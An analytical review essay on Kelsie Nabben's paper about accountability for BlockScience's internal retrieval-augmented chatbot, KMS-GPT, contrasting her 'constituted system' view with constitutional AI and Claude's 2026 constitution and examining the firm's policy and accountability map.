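# Kelsie Nabben's "AI as a constituted system: accountability lessons from an LLM experiment"

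## What the paper argues and how it differs from constitutional AI

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and answers a prompt by predicting what text comes next. Many organisations now connect LLMs to their own documents and let staff ask them questions, so someone has to be accountable for the answers. Kelsie Nabben's *AI as a constituted system* (2024) examines how one firm dealt with this. Nabben is an ethnographer, a researcher who studies a group by taking part in its activities, and she wrote the paper as a Max Weber Fellow at the European University Institute in Florence. The journal *Data & Policy* accepted it in May 2024 based on the Data for Policy conference's review and published it in volume 6 as article e57.

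Nabben asks how to make LLMs more accountable to their users. She studied this at BlockScience, a private engineering services firm where she also did contract work, while colleagues built KMS-GPT, an internal chatbot that drew on the firm's records. She concludes that people can hold an AI system to account, at least within a bounded setting, if they treat it as an arrangement of people, data, infrastructure, rules and institutions that people chose and can change. She contrasts this view with constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training an AI model with a written list of principles. This contrast is the most debatable part of her argument, and it has become more topical since Anthropic published a long new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026.

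### Who answers to whom

Nabben starts from a strict definition of accountability, which Bovens set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor must answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister questioned by a parliamentary committee is being held to account in this sense, but an official who issues a statement and takes no questions has only informed the public.

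*Two Concepts of Accountability*, by Bovens, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, meaning a set of standards for judging how public actors behave. Nabben similarly distinguishes "mechanistic" from "normative" accountability, which makes her criticism of constitutional AI easier to follow.

Algorithms complicate accountability because it is no longer obvious who the actor is. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, reviewed 242 articles on algorithmic accountability from 2008 to 2018. Under Wieringa's definition, which *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* quotes in a study of a Dutch legal case, the algorithmic system is what has to be explained, and someone else has to explain it. On Nabben's reading of Wieringa, that may be the developer, the firm, a contractor or whoever deployed the system.

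Nabben therefore defines accountability as "the ability for those that constitute an algorithm to accept responsibility" for what it does, and to be held to account. She places the burden on people because an algorithm cannot face consequences in the way a human or an organisation can. She makes this point only briefly, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. A firm can lose a client or a lawsuit, and an employee can lose a job. Engineers can retrain a model or switch it off, but that is a repair, and the firm bears the cost. Asking the model for an explanation doesn't help much either, because somebody has to check that output too. When the body overseeing operations at BlockScience wanted to know why the chatbot had behaved as it did, it often asked the engineer who led the project.

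Her wording is looser than Bovens's, though. He requires an obligation to explain, while she refers to an ability to accept responsibility, which people can decline to use. Her definition also leaves out the forum. The rest of the paper supplies one, but a reader who uses the definition on its own will lose the part that makes accountability enforceable.

### What "constituted" adds

Nabben uses "AI as a constituted system" to mean that an AI system consists of social, technical, economic, institutional and legal parts, all of which people choose and can change. The idea comes from infrastructure studies, where researchers treat a technology as inseparable from the people, resources and maintenance that keep it running. People constitute a system when they set it up, and again each time they change a permission or rewrite a policy.

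Suppose an office chatbot shows an employee a passage from a client's confidential contract. Someone who looks only at the model will ask why it produced that passage, and may decide that it needs better training. Someone who looks at the constituted system will ask who put the contract into the searchable database, who could read the channel where the answer appeared, and who has the authority to take the file out. The remedy is probably to delete a file. The model stays exactly as it was. Each of those questions also has a person or a group for an answer, which gives a forum somebody to question. (BlockScience took this route with confidentiality in general: it kept client material out of the chatbot's data.)

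### How constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. The usual way to make a model less harmful was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. That takes tens of thousands of human judgements, and nobody can read them all and work out their combined effect on the model. Bai and colleagues kept the human judgements of helpfulness but replaced those of harm with a short list of written principles.

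Their procedure begins with a model trained only to be helpful. The researchers give it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, the prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first answer names an app that can do it. The researchers then instruct the model to identify what is harmful in that answer, and it generates a critique that mentions privacy and possible illegality. They next instruct it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the hacking. The researchers ran this cycle four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then trained a second model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

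In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the newly trained model produces two answers to the same prompt. A separate "feedback model" receives both answers along with a principle for choosing between them, such as preferring the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers record the probability the feedback model assigns to each answer and combine these machine-made comparisons with human comparisons of helpfulness. They use the combined data to train a preference model that scores answers, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well.

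The method worked by the researchers' measures. In comparisons by paid human raters, the resulting assistant was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained on human feedback alone, and it was almost never evasive. But with too much training it became preachy and used stock reassurances, and the critiques it generated were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the rewrites improved the responses.

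Nabben describes constitutional AI as letting AI agents "self-monitor their behaviour against these rules". This is slightly inaccurate for the 2022 version, in which the self-critique happens during training and the finished assistant does not consult the rules again or report to anyone about them. Bai and colleagues partly anticipated another of her points, writing in a footnote that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them, and that the principles should vary with a model's use and location.

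In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested letting the public help write a model's constitution. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, describes the experiment in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). The partners invited roughly 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles through Polis, an online platform (*Positive Alignment*, 2026). The researchers then compared a model trained on the resulting "public constitution" with one trained on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions overlapped by about half, with the public's version putting more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

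### Nabben's objection, and whether it holds

Nabben does not dispute these results, but she calls the constitutional approach limiting because it treats a constitution as a closed set of norms in plain language, whereas running an LLM also involves servers, data access, permissions and people who enforce policies. She also asks how an entire democratic country could agree on preferences and express them to an algorithm. As the number of actors and goals grows, she expects it to become harder to assign responsibility, monitor behaviour and enforce rules.

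Nabben's sharper criticism concerns enforcement. Jan Leike, then co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, had suggested that small deliberating groups of citizens, or "mini-publics", could write constitutions for models. Nabben grants that this offers "some normative accountability", but she finds no concrete mechanism in it and no "actors to hold accountable". She contrasts her own approach with Anthropic's poll in the same passage. In Bovens's terms, written principles provide the standards but not the institution that applies them.

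This is uneven as a criticism of constitutional AI itself. Bai and colleagues wanted to make a model less harmful with fewer human labels, and a training method has no reason to include an appeals procedure. In Nabben's own case, KMS-GPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and her inventory of the system has one line on how OpenAI trained that model. If BlockScience had picked a model trained with constitutional AI, that line would have changed, but the firm could have kept its policy, oversight body and data rules as they were. Constitutional AI looks like one possible part of a constituted system, so it is odd to present it as the rival.

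Written principles also do more for accountability than Nabben acknowledges. A forum needs a standard to judge by, and 16 sentences that anyone can read are a better standard than a mass of private labels. Bai and colleagues cited this kind of transparency as one reason for developing the method.

Still, Nabben could fairly reply that the developers themselves took the method beyond training. Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitutional" partly to stress that anyone who deploys a general AI system must choose principles "to govern it". The poll went further, because asking a representative sample of the public to write the principles makes most sense if the public ought to have a say. Once a company presents principles in that light, it is fair to ask who can question the company about them and what happens if its answers are poor. The poll does badly on this test, since respondents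 contributed to an experiment whose outcome Anthropic remained free to set aside. Abiri thinks Anthropic did set it aside, as he finds neither a reference to the experiment nor any of its lessons in the 2026 constitution.

This reply supports a narrower claim than Nabben's, which is that principles alone do not make anyone answerable, even when a thousand people help to write them. It doesn't show that an organisation has to choose between training a model on principles and building institutions around it.

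### Claude's constitution of January 2026

The constitution now under debate is quite different from the one Nabben had in view. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2023 text as a set of short, rigid rules, formatted for AI feedback and taken from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its successor, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), runs to some 80 pages and is written primarily for Claude. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that it wants models to understand the reasons for the behaviour it asks of them, so that they can apply broad principles in unforeseen situations. A few absolute prohibitions remain. Anthropic also still uses the text in training. Claude models use it to generate example conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can train later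 models on the results.

Anthropic says it uses "constitution" in a sense close to what "constitutes" Claude, which sounds similar to Nabben's use of the word. But Anthropic means the framework from which the model's character and values emerge, while Nabben means the people, servers, contracts and rules around a model.

Askell and colleagues are frank about who decides. The document distinguishes three "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Where these conflict over safety, Anthropic's legitimate decision-making processes "get the final say". The company acknowledges that government regulation can influence its decisions. It also mentions internal mechanisms meant to prevent its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and it hopes to strengthen its policies so that outsiders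 can trust its conduct more easily. In a passage about competition and commercial pressure, it takes "full responsibility" for its actions. Anthropic says it publishes the document so that readers can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended and send useful feedback.

Nabben's complaint about a missing actor does not fit the constitution, which names one repeatedly. The forum is still hard to find. Readers may send feedback, but the constitution gives no outside body the power to demand an explanation or impose a penalty.

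Several critics took up this gap in 2026, none of them citing Nabben. Within weeks of the release, Suzanne Nossel wrote in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the document had no user rights, no appeals or remedies, and no independent review of Anthropic's choices. Nossel sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, but she was writing for herself. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object that one company drafts the text, applies it and revises it. They argue that it is contracts and usage policies that bind the parties in practice. They say the constitution leaves open what recourse a hospital or university would have if it built its work around Claude and Anthropic then changed the rules.

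A dispute with the US military tested the argument about contracts. *Claude's Constitution* covers Anthropic's general-access models but excepts some specialised ones, and the web version still included that exception in late November 2026. In February the Department of Defense demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. According to Abiri, the constitution played no role in the confrontation, and the limits that mattered were contractual. This is some of the best evidence since 2024 for Nabben's general view, because the rules that mattered were outside the written principles.

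Abiri argues that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs. He wants public institutions to decide the principles, perhaps with citizens drafting them. Nabben would probably not support this, since she doubts that accountability can work at that scale and prefers small, local systems.

The same reply applies to the critics' case as to hers, because a company may give its account somewhere other than in its model's constitution. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat every year, Anthropic promises the public "an honest accounting of our work". The report closes with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board. A trust with that power comes closer to Bovens's forum than anything in the constitution. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own structure, and Nossel asked for an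 independent body and a way for users to contest what Claude does.

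## How the study was done and what happened with KMS-GPT

Nabben studied one chatbot at one firm, BlockScience, where she was also a member of the team. She used digital ethnography, in which the researcher takes part online. This suited BlockScience because its staff work remotely across several time zones. Conversations that a visitor might overhear in an office took place on video calls or in Slack, a workplace messaging app.

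Nabben collected call recordings and Slack threads, interviewed colleagues without a fixed list of questions, tried the bot herself and reflected on meetings she had attended. She had university ethics approval and put no raw or sensitive research data into ChatGPT. She describes herself as an insider, because she had access to the system and the discussions about it, and an outsider, because she was a social scientist in a firm of engineers.

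Infrastructure studies counts upkeep as part of a technology, so Nabben could treat a server timeout or a file permission as evidence, along with what people said about their values.

Some digital ethnographers already had tools, dating back to 2022, for getting consent more formally. *Building the Loop* (Rennie, Nabben and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Telescope, which lets participants mark a Slack message as relevant to the research by adding a telescope emoji. A bot then asks the message's author for permission to use it, and the author can later withdraw that permission. Nabben's 2024 paper doesn't describe asking for consent message by message.

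### From a company document to a reply in Slack

BlockScience had a knowledge management system (KMS) before it considered a chatbot. The KMS was a database of non-confidential files, recordings and messages that staff could search from an internal web page. KMS-GPT connected an LLM to that database using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant documents and gives them to a model with the question, without retraining the model.

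Software first turned each piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a passage about reimbursing flights ends up close to one about hotel bills and far from one about database design. The team kept these lists in a vector store, a database that software can search by distance. When an employee asked a question in Slack, the software found the stored passages closest to it and sent them to OpenAI's model along with the question. The bot then posted the model's answer in Slack.

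Staff often tested the bot by asking it and the ordinary ChatGPT the same question. One was about "self-infrastructuring", a term from an article Nabben published in 2023. ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2021, replied that the term was not well defined or widely used. After the team added more material to the database, KMS-GPT gave a full paragraph about communities building and governing their own digital infrastructure. The comparison shows that retrieval can help a chatbot answer questions about work published after its training data ended.

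In a 2024 blog post quoted in BMann Consulting's *Article*, BlockScience said it used an LLM as the interface to its database to anchor conversations in what the database contained. RAG makes this more likely but can't guarantee it. If the search returns the wrong passages, the model will still produce a fluent answer, based either on those passages or on what it learned in OpenAI's training.

Nabben often writes that BlockScience "trained" the model on its own data, which is confusing because her technical account describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). She contrasts RAG with fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers by training it further on specialised text. Orion Reed, the researcher who led the project, told her that fine-tuning would be "very expensive" for minimal gain.

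The wording matters for accountability. If BlockScience had trained the model on the confidential client contract in the earlier example, deleting the file would not have removed what the model had learned from it. With retrieval, an engineer can delete the file and its embeddings, and the search will no longer find them. A reader who takes "trained" literally would think the firm had a much harder problem than it did, and might look to OpenAI for the remedy.

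Nabben also writes that the firm deployed "a private instance on our own servers". That can only apply to the software around the model, because the model was OpenAI's closed product. Reed's messages about slow calls to OpenAI indicate that the bot sent its requests there. BlockScience's *koi*, a public index of the project's code, lists a Slack bot with its own vector store, which fits this reading.

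BlockScience controlled which documents went into the database, how the software searched them, who could use the bot and whether it ran. OpenAI controlled the model, its training, the limits on how much text it would process at once and the policy on what data from queries was stored. The software sent OpenAI each question along with the passages it had retrieved to answer it, so keeping material private depended partly on OpenAI's terms. Nabben acknowledges that BlockScience's data settings relied on OpenAI not changing its policies.

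### From a passing remark to a company project

The idea for the chatbot came from a weekly research call. Reed had stayed up until midnight to join and ask for feedback on the searchable database, and Nabben told him she didn't use it. When she needed the travel policy or a recording, she asked a colleague who was likely to know. After almost an hour, she said it would be cool to have an interface like ChatGPT's, and Reed said they could do that. He worked on the chatbot with Michael Zargham, the firm's founder and a control theorist, the database engineer David Sisson and the software developer Luke Miller.

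Two days later the bot was live in Slack, though it could not yet answer questions. In an early test, the team asked for a short blog post on why LLMs would benefit professional service firms, and the bot took five and a half minutes to post "Getting ready to dance…". A second attempt produced "Making it all up…". Nabben treats these as responses that showed how much the technology still had to improve. They look more like placeholder text that the software displayed while it waited for the model, especially since Reed attributed the problem to timeouts. After he restarted the bot with a time limit four times as long, it produced a post that Nabben thought was not bad at all.

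At first Reed ran the bot on his own laptop, so nobody could use it when the laptop was closed and offline. Colleagues who asked it a question sometimes got a reply from Reed instead, explaining that he had been on a train. This was poor infrastructure, but it made responsibility easy to trace, because everyone knew whose machine it was and whom to ask.

Nick Hirannet, the chief operating officer, soon called the work amazing but asked the team to confirm what data they had fed into the bot, in case they risked breaching confidentiality or a non-disclosure agreement. Nabben calls this a key turning point. The team had used files that did not belong to particular projects, meeting recordings that staff could share internally, Slack channels open to the whole firm, public code repositories, and all of BlockScience's published blog posts and papers. The firm's access rules had already separated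 this material from client work. However, Hirannet asked only after the data had gone in, so if the engineers had included confidential material, some of it might already have reached OpenAI.

Staff also tested whether the bot protected personal privacy by asking it who worked for BlockScience. It replied that it had no specific information about individual employees and described the team in general terms. Nabben calls the bot's responses sound, though she allows that limits in the data may explain them. But the database contained the firm's published papers and blogs, which would normally carry their authors' names. The bot may have answered wrongly because its search missed those names, rather than withholding them for privacy. A single prompt can't rule this out, and a differently worded one might have produced a list of names.

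The Operations Council, which oversaw operations and the firm's policy on using LLMs, had meanwhile suggested asking the bot to draft that policy. (Nabben recounts this before Hirannet's question but dates neither.) In the end Daniel "Furf", from the operations team, used ChatGPT for the basic structure and adapted the result to the firm's values. The finished policy includes a note disclosing that GPT-3.5 supplied some of its structure and content.

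The policy encouraged staff to use LLMs where they expected a gain in efficiency or productivity. It required them to protect confidential information and to raise doubts or possible violations with the Operations Council. Staff could not use KMS-GPT for client projects or external content at this stage, because the firm would be liable for any misuse.

Furf circulated his draft with a list of open questions. He asked whether internal documents had to cite an LLM, and the firm decided they did not. He also asked whether generated code should follow the same rules as generated prose, since using an LLM for code felt to him more like using a calculator. Nabben does not report what the firm decided about code. Her account is valuable here because readers of a finished policy could not normally tell which rules its writers had been unsure about.

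The discussion of citations also led the team to make the bot show its sources. A colleague named Danilo had proposed a standard way of citing LLM output, with the model version and, optionally, the query, so that others could trace it. When Reed announced the new version of the bot, he said it would list up to five sources for each answer, but warned that the list was raw search output and could look noisy or irrelevant. Because a listed source is only a passage the search retrieved, the user still has to open it to find out whether it supports the answer.

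The first experiment ended informally, and BlockScience then revived it with a proper budget as "Project Goldfish". Sisson explained the name by saying that goldfish are common pets that tend to die, after which the owner wants another. The team drew up a project plan and intended to move the system from Reed's laptop to a permanent cloud server. They also renamed the bot KMS-LLM, because they had been exploring models from other developers, such as Mistral, and did not want to depend on OpenAI. The next step was to connect the system with those of other organisations, which led to the software now called Knowledge Organisation Infrastructure (KOI).

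### An answer that only sounded right

Nabben quotes one exchange at length to show both the bot's weaknesses and its ability to explain the firm's ideas. Reed asked it to define computer-aided governance, a central concept in BlockScience's research. It described a decision-support process that uses technology to evaluate the likely results of policies. When Reed asked it to expand on that, the bot incorrectly replied that its previous answer had been about its capabilities as a language model. Reed told the channel he was not sure why it did this.

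He reminded the bot that he had meant computer-aided governance. This time it described the use of technology in the decisions of "government entities", with digital platforms to engage citizens. Nabben writes that it "responded accurately" and attributes this to the firm's custom data.

BlockScience's own definition does not support her. BlockScience's *CAG MAP*, a public guide to the method, describes tools that help people draft and analyse governance proposals. The method assumes nothing about how a system is governed and is meant for any system whose stakeholders have to compromise. Stakeholders observe the system, map it and model it in code, then debate their findings, make a decision and monitor the results. In the guide's code repository (*CAG MAP*, 2021), the firm recommends an article on data-driven governance in "distributed organizations". Government could be one application,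 but the bot treated it as the whole subject. The bot was right about using data to predict the effects of policies, but its first answer had covered that without the mistake.

The most likely explanation is that the search failed. "Could you expand on that?" contains nothing to search for, and the bot seems to have had little or no memory of the conversation. Reed's later update added a memory for each thread, which suggests that the team had diagnosed the problem similarly. The third answer reads like a general model's output about technology in government. The guide had been public since 2021 and BlockScience's open repositories were among the bot's sources, so the correct definition was probably in the material the bot could search.

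This was a small error about an obscure term, but it affects how far a reader can rely on the paper's other judgements of quality. Nabben knew the firm's research well and still accepted a fluent answer that the firm's public guide contradicts, so a new employee would have been less likely to notice the error.

### The bot's replies as source material

The database included Slack channels open to the whole firm, and the bot posted its replies in Slack, so its own answers entered the database. If someone asked "What is KMS?" and a colleague asked the same thing a week later, the search could find the first reply, a strong match because it covered the same topic, and the model could repeat it without drawing on the original documents.

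Nabben presents this mainly as an obstacle to testing, since staff could not tell a fresh answer from a recycled one. It could also have preserved mistakes. Once the bot had posted its answer about government entities, the search could retrieve that answer as BlockScience material on computer-aided governance, and nothing in Nabben's account suggests that it would rank below the firm's own guide. The loop also makes a leaked contract harder to remove. If the bot had quoted the contract in an open channel, deleting the original file would have left the quotation in the database, so someone would have had to find the reply too.

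Reed and Zargham discussed letting staff rate answers with emojis, such as a green circle for a good answer and a red one for a bad one. The ratings would change how the software calculated distance. Suppose a bad reply sits at a distance of 0.2 from a question and the right document at 0.3, so that the search prefers the reply. If red circles doubled the reply's distance to 0.4, the document would come first. (These numbers are only an illustration, as the paper gives no formula.)

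Nabben says that rating answers "became a way" for staff to express preferences about the bot's behaviour, but she describes the mechanism only as under discussion and reports no results. Ratings would have given ordinary users some influence over the system without an engineer's help. But people can only mark down errors they notice, and staff might well have given the answer about government entities a green circle. Leaving the bot's own messages out of the database would have been a simpler fix, although the team might then have lost useful threads in which staff corrected the bot.

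### An insider's view of one firm

An outside researcher who arrived later and asked for documents would have received the LLM policy and perhaps a diagram of the system. They would probably not have learned that the bot went offline because its host was on a train, or that the chief operating officer asked about the data only after the engineers had loaded it. Nabben's closeness to the work also let her quote the messages themselves, so readers can check her interpretation, and the case against her reading of the governance exchange rests largely on her own transcript.

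That closeness is also a weakness of the study. Nabben did contract work for BlockScience, and her remark on the research call prompted the chatbot she then studied. Her article supplied one of the test questions. She had also written with Zargham about digital constitutions, so she already shared some of the ideas she later found in use at the firm. She is open about most of this and mentions the contract work in her first paragraph, but she declares no competing interest in the paper's formal statement. In the acknowledgements, she thanks Zargham, Reed, Sisson and Miller for access and feedback. None of this makes her account untrue, but all the named people at the firm who commented on her account had reason to want the project to look good, and she mentions no staff member who opposed the project.

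BlockScience was also an unusually easy place to find thoughtful governance. Its staff study how groups set rules for digital systems, and Nabben says they had already been thinking about constitutions for research. The firm was small and private, with a clear chain of authority, and the bot had no outside users. A hospital or city council would have staff less interested in the subject, and a wrong answer would affect far more people. Nabben didn't study a second organisation for comparison, so she can't separate the effect of the firm's rules from the effect of its size or unusual staff.

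Nabben's claims about performance are the hardest to assess. She does not say how many people she interviewed, how many calls she recorded or how she chose the exchanges she quotes. Reed reported that a new version created embeddings about 100 times faster, but nobody seems to have counted how often the answers were right. Nabben writes that the team considered KMS-GPT one of its most exciting projects, and she came to think of it as an aid to her memory. Her original complaint was that she didn't use the knowledge system, but the paper has no figures on how many of her colleagues used the chatbot or how often.

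## The accountability map and the lessons drawn from it

Nabben has little evidence on how often KMS-GPT was right, but she is precise about who was responsible for it. She sets this out in a table of 22 rows, which appears in the paper's PDF but not in its web text. The table works as an accountability map. Each row takes one part of the system and gives either what BlockScience had decided about it or who was in charge of it. These are the most important entries, in shortened form:

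| Heading | Row | Entry for KMS-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Purpose | An interactive source of knowledge to support existing work |
| | People in direct contact with the system | BlockScience and its team members |
| | People further away | Not applicable, because staff did not use outputs for clients or the public at this stage |
| | Values | Safe and ethical use, privacy, disclosure, productivity, respect for copyright, human review of outputs |
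| Technical | Model | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| | Data going in | Non-sensitive company archives, including open Slack channels |
| | Access to design and set-up | The project's technical team |
| | Access to use | Team members who join the KMS-GPT Slack channel |
| | Outputs | Internal testing only |
| Economic | Funding | BlockScience's own research and development |
| | Outside costs | An OpenAI account and other cloud services |
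| Internal institutional | Monitoring | The technical team and the Operations Council, under the LLM policy |
| | Reviews | Weekly for the technical team, monthly for the wider team |
| | Misuse by people | Emergency response by the Operations Council and a situation report, plus a review meeting with the team member if necessary |
| | Misbehaviour by the model | Review by the technical team, which can change data access or server settings, or switch the model off |
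| | Enforcement | The powers of a private company over its own affairs |
| External legal | Relevant law | US law, with regard for staff elsewhere; non-disclosure agreements; intellectual property; staff members' personal data |

Most of the values come from the firm's LLM policy. One of these, that staff must review every output before sharing it, fits KMS-GPT badly. Someone pasting a paragraph from ChatGPT into a report can review it first, but KMS-GPT posted its answers straight into Slack, where colleagues could read them at the same time as the person who had asked.

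The map's access rows also seem simpler than Nabben's account. According to the map, the bot's users were the people who joined the KMS-GPT channel, but she quotes Reed asking it questions in a separate channel for LLM research. The arrangement may have changed during the project. The discrepancy matters because everyone in a channel can see the answers posted there.

The economic rows help to show who could have stopped the project. BlockScience paid for it from its own funds, so the team had no outside funder to report to and the firm alone decided whether to continue.

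The internal institutional rows cover what happens when something goes wrong. BlockScience sensibly separated misuse by people from misbehaviour by the model, since they need different remedies, such as a review meeting for an employee and a changed server setting for the chatbot. Oddly, though, an employee who misused the bot would answer to the Operations Council, while the technical team would review its own system if the bot misbehaved. The council shared the monitoring, so it could presumably have stepped in, but the map gives it no part in judging the engineers' work at that point.

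Nabben connects the map to technical, social and institutional accountability. Technical accountability means that developers build a system other people can inspect, so that those people can trace its decisions to processes they understand. KMS-GPT partly met this standard. Its source list traced an answer to stored passages, but nobody at BlockScience could look inside GPT-4 to see why it had turned those passages into that answer.

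Social accountability means that a system respects the norms of the people who use it or whom its outputs affect, and that they have a say in its design. BlockScience's staff did have a say, since they could comment on the draft policy and suggest features. Institutional accountability covers an organisation's internal policies and practices, and here the paper has the most to show. (For rules that involve regulators and other outsiders, Nabben uses the term "organisational accountability". Her case doesn't test this, because no regulator, court or client takes part in it.)

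### Lessons from the case

In her abstract, Nabben credits the firm's success to its policymaking, clear lines of responsibility and local feedback. She doesn't list her lessons, but the paper contains at least five that another organisation could use. The evidence for them varies.

An organisation should decide what its system is for and whom it affects. Nabben takes up a hypothesis by Holmström and Hällgren (2022) that organisations need a clearly defined purpose to set up AI well. At BlockScience, the bot's purpose was to help staff find the firm's own knowledge, and the team could judge its answers against that. The firm also put statements of its mission into the database, and Nabben describes these as a basis for the bot's reasoning. That is doubtful in a system that uses retrieval, because the software would find the mission statement when somebody asked about the mission, but probably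 not when they asked about travel expenses. The purpose seems to have guided mainly the people who ran the bot.

The advice to govern the data has better support. Because BlockScience already kept client files separate, the team could answer the chief operating officer's question about confidentiality without searching through everything it had loaded. Reed also concluded that LLMs as an interface "are only as good as the underlying data structure".

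As far as Nabben describes it, the firm controlled documents only as they entered the database. Anyone who could use the bot could then get an answer drawn from any of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring retrieval systems to limit access to each individual document. The software would have to check that the person asking may read a file before passing any of it to the model. KMS-GPT could manage without this check while every document was open to all staff, but a firm would need it if its chatbot were to cover client work.

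Another lesson is to develop the written policy and the software together. The clearest example is the discussion of how to cite LLMs, which led the team to make the bot list its sources. Other rules had no such feature to support them. Nabben describes nothing that would have stopped an employee from copying an answer into a client report, or that recorded whether anyone had reviewed an output. Furf also asked whether the policy should treat KMS-GPT differently from ChatGPT, but Nabben doesn't report an answer. The difference matters because with ChatGPT the main danger to confidentiality is what staff type in, while with KMS-GPT it is also what the database already holds.

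An organisation should also name who monitors the system and who can intervene. The map does this well, but names and meeting dates alone are weak evidence that anyone would intervene. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies relevant to accountability for LLM applications and warned that a committee may meet without any record that it ever changed a decision. Nabben reports how often BlockScience held review meetings but mentions no decision that came out of one. The chief operating officer's question, which he asked in Slack outside any scheduled review, is better evidence that somebody would step in.

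The map has no row for keeping records either. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a chronological log of what changed in a system, when, and who authorised it, with protection against unnoticed edits. The log would cover each new version of the prompts and document index, so an investigator could work out which version produced a given answer. At BlockScience, Reed's Slack announcements served as an informal log. They were probably enough for one bot and a few engineers, but would be hard to rely on after a year of changes.

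The last lesson is to keep humans answerable, as the Operations Council did when it took its questions about the bot's behaviour to Reed. Nabben concludes that AI can be an intermediary between people but "not a substitute for human explanation". The council's habit is better evidence for this conclusion than a written rule would be, because it shows what people did when they wanted an explanation.

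Reed could not always explain the model's answers, but he could account for his own choices, such as which files he had loaded and how the search worked. A forum can judge those choices even when the model's workings are obscure. This arrangement was weak because it depended so much on one person. If Reed had left, the council would still have had a "project technical team" on its map, but perhaps nobody who knew the system well enough to answer questions about it.

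### A hypothetical leak

A hypothetical case shows how the map would work. Suppose BlockScience has agreed a discounted fee with a client under a non-disclosure agreement. Somebody mentions the fee in a meeting, a colleague stores the recording where all staff can watch it, and the transcript goes into the database. Weeks later, an employee asks KMS-GPT in an open Slack channel how the firm prices simulation work, and the bot replies with the client's name and fee.

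The Operations Council would probably turn to Reed first. He could identify the recording and explain that the search had found the transcript because it was close to the question. But he wouldn't know why the recording was among the shareable ones, so the council would have to question the colleague who had stored it there. The firm would owe the client an explanation.

Who judges the leak depends on whether BlockScience calls it misuse or misbehaviour, and neither word fits. The colleague who misfiled the recording may never have used the bot, and the bot found a relevant passage and answered from it, as its engineers had built it to do. If the firm calls the leak misuse, the council responds and writes a situation report; if it calls it misbehaviour, the technical team conducts the review, even though its own decision to load the recordings is part of what needs judging. The council could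 sensibly take on both questions, but the map doesn't require it to.

The map is more helpful in showing what the firm could change. The technical team could switch off the bot while investigating, then delete the transcript and the bot's reply, and exclude meeting recordings from then on. But none of this would remove any copy of the passage that OpenAI had kept.

The paper doesn't show how well BlockScience would carry out these steps. Nabben reports no case in which the firm used a sanction on its list, whether an emergency response, a review meeting with a team member or switching the model off.

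### OpenAI and the clients

OpenAI should be on the map as a stakeholder under Nabben's own definition. Her first group of stakeholders is those in direct contact with the system, its inputs or its outputs. OpenAI received the inputs and its model produced the outputs, yet it appears only as the maker of the model and as an account to pay for.

This leaves out a company that controlled part of the risk. *Position is Power* (2025) describes an "accountability horizon" in AI supply chains, where each organisation can see only the instructions it added. In the hypothetical leak, BlockScience could not see how OpenAI handled the passage, and OpenAI could not have known that the fee was secret.

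A supplier can also cause a leak by itself. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an office assistant, summarised emails that carried a confidentiality label, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The bug, which came to light on 21 January 2026, affected users' Sent and Draft folders and bypassed controls meant to keep the assistant out. The labels were in place but the software did not enforce them, so Microsoft had to correct the fault, and it deployed a fix.

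*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would consider everyone in such chains who adds to a risk, and divide responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. On that test, BlockScience would still bear most of the responsibility for the leaked fee, because it knew the fee was secret and could have kept the recording out. OpenAI would have to answer for what it stored, but BlockScience would have limited means of making it do so, mainly its contract and the option of switching suppliers. Nabben lists control over commercial models, and its effect on accountability, as a subject for further research.

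The clients are missing for a different reason. Nabben marks the row for more distant stakeholders "N/A" because staff did not use the bot's outputs for client projects or public material. That reason covers harm from outputs, but in the hypothetical case the harm to the client begins with an input. The legal row gives the client some protection, since the firm must respect its non-disclosure agreements. But a client can only enforce an agreement if it learns of the breach, and nobody on the map is responsible for telling it. The client also has no forum inside BlockScience where it could ask questions.

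Chaturvedi and colleagues treat affected people and regulators as forums to which the organisations behind a system must answer. They also found that studies of accountability cover enforcement and redress less often than any other aspect, so Nabben's omission is common.

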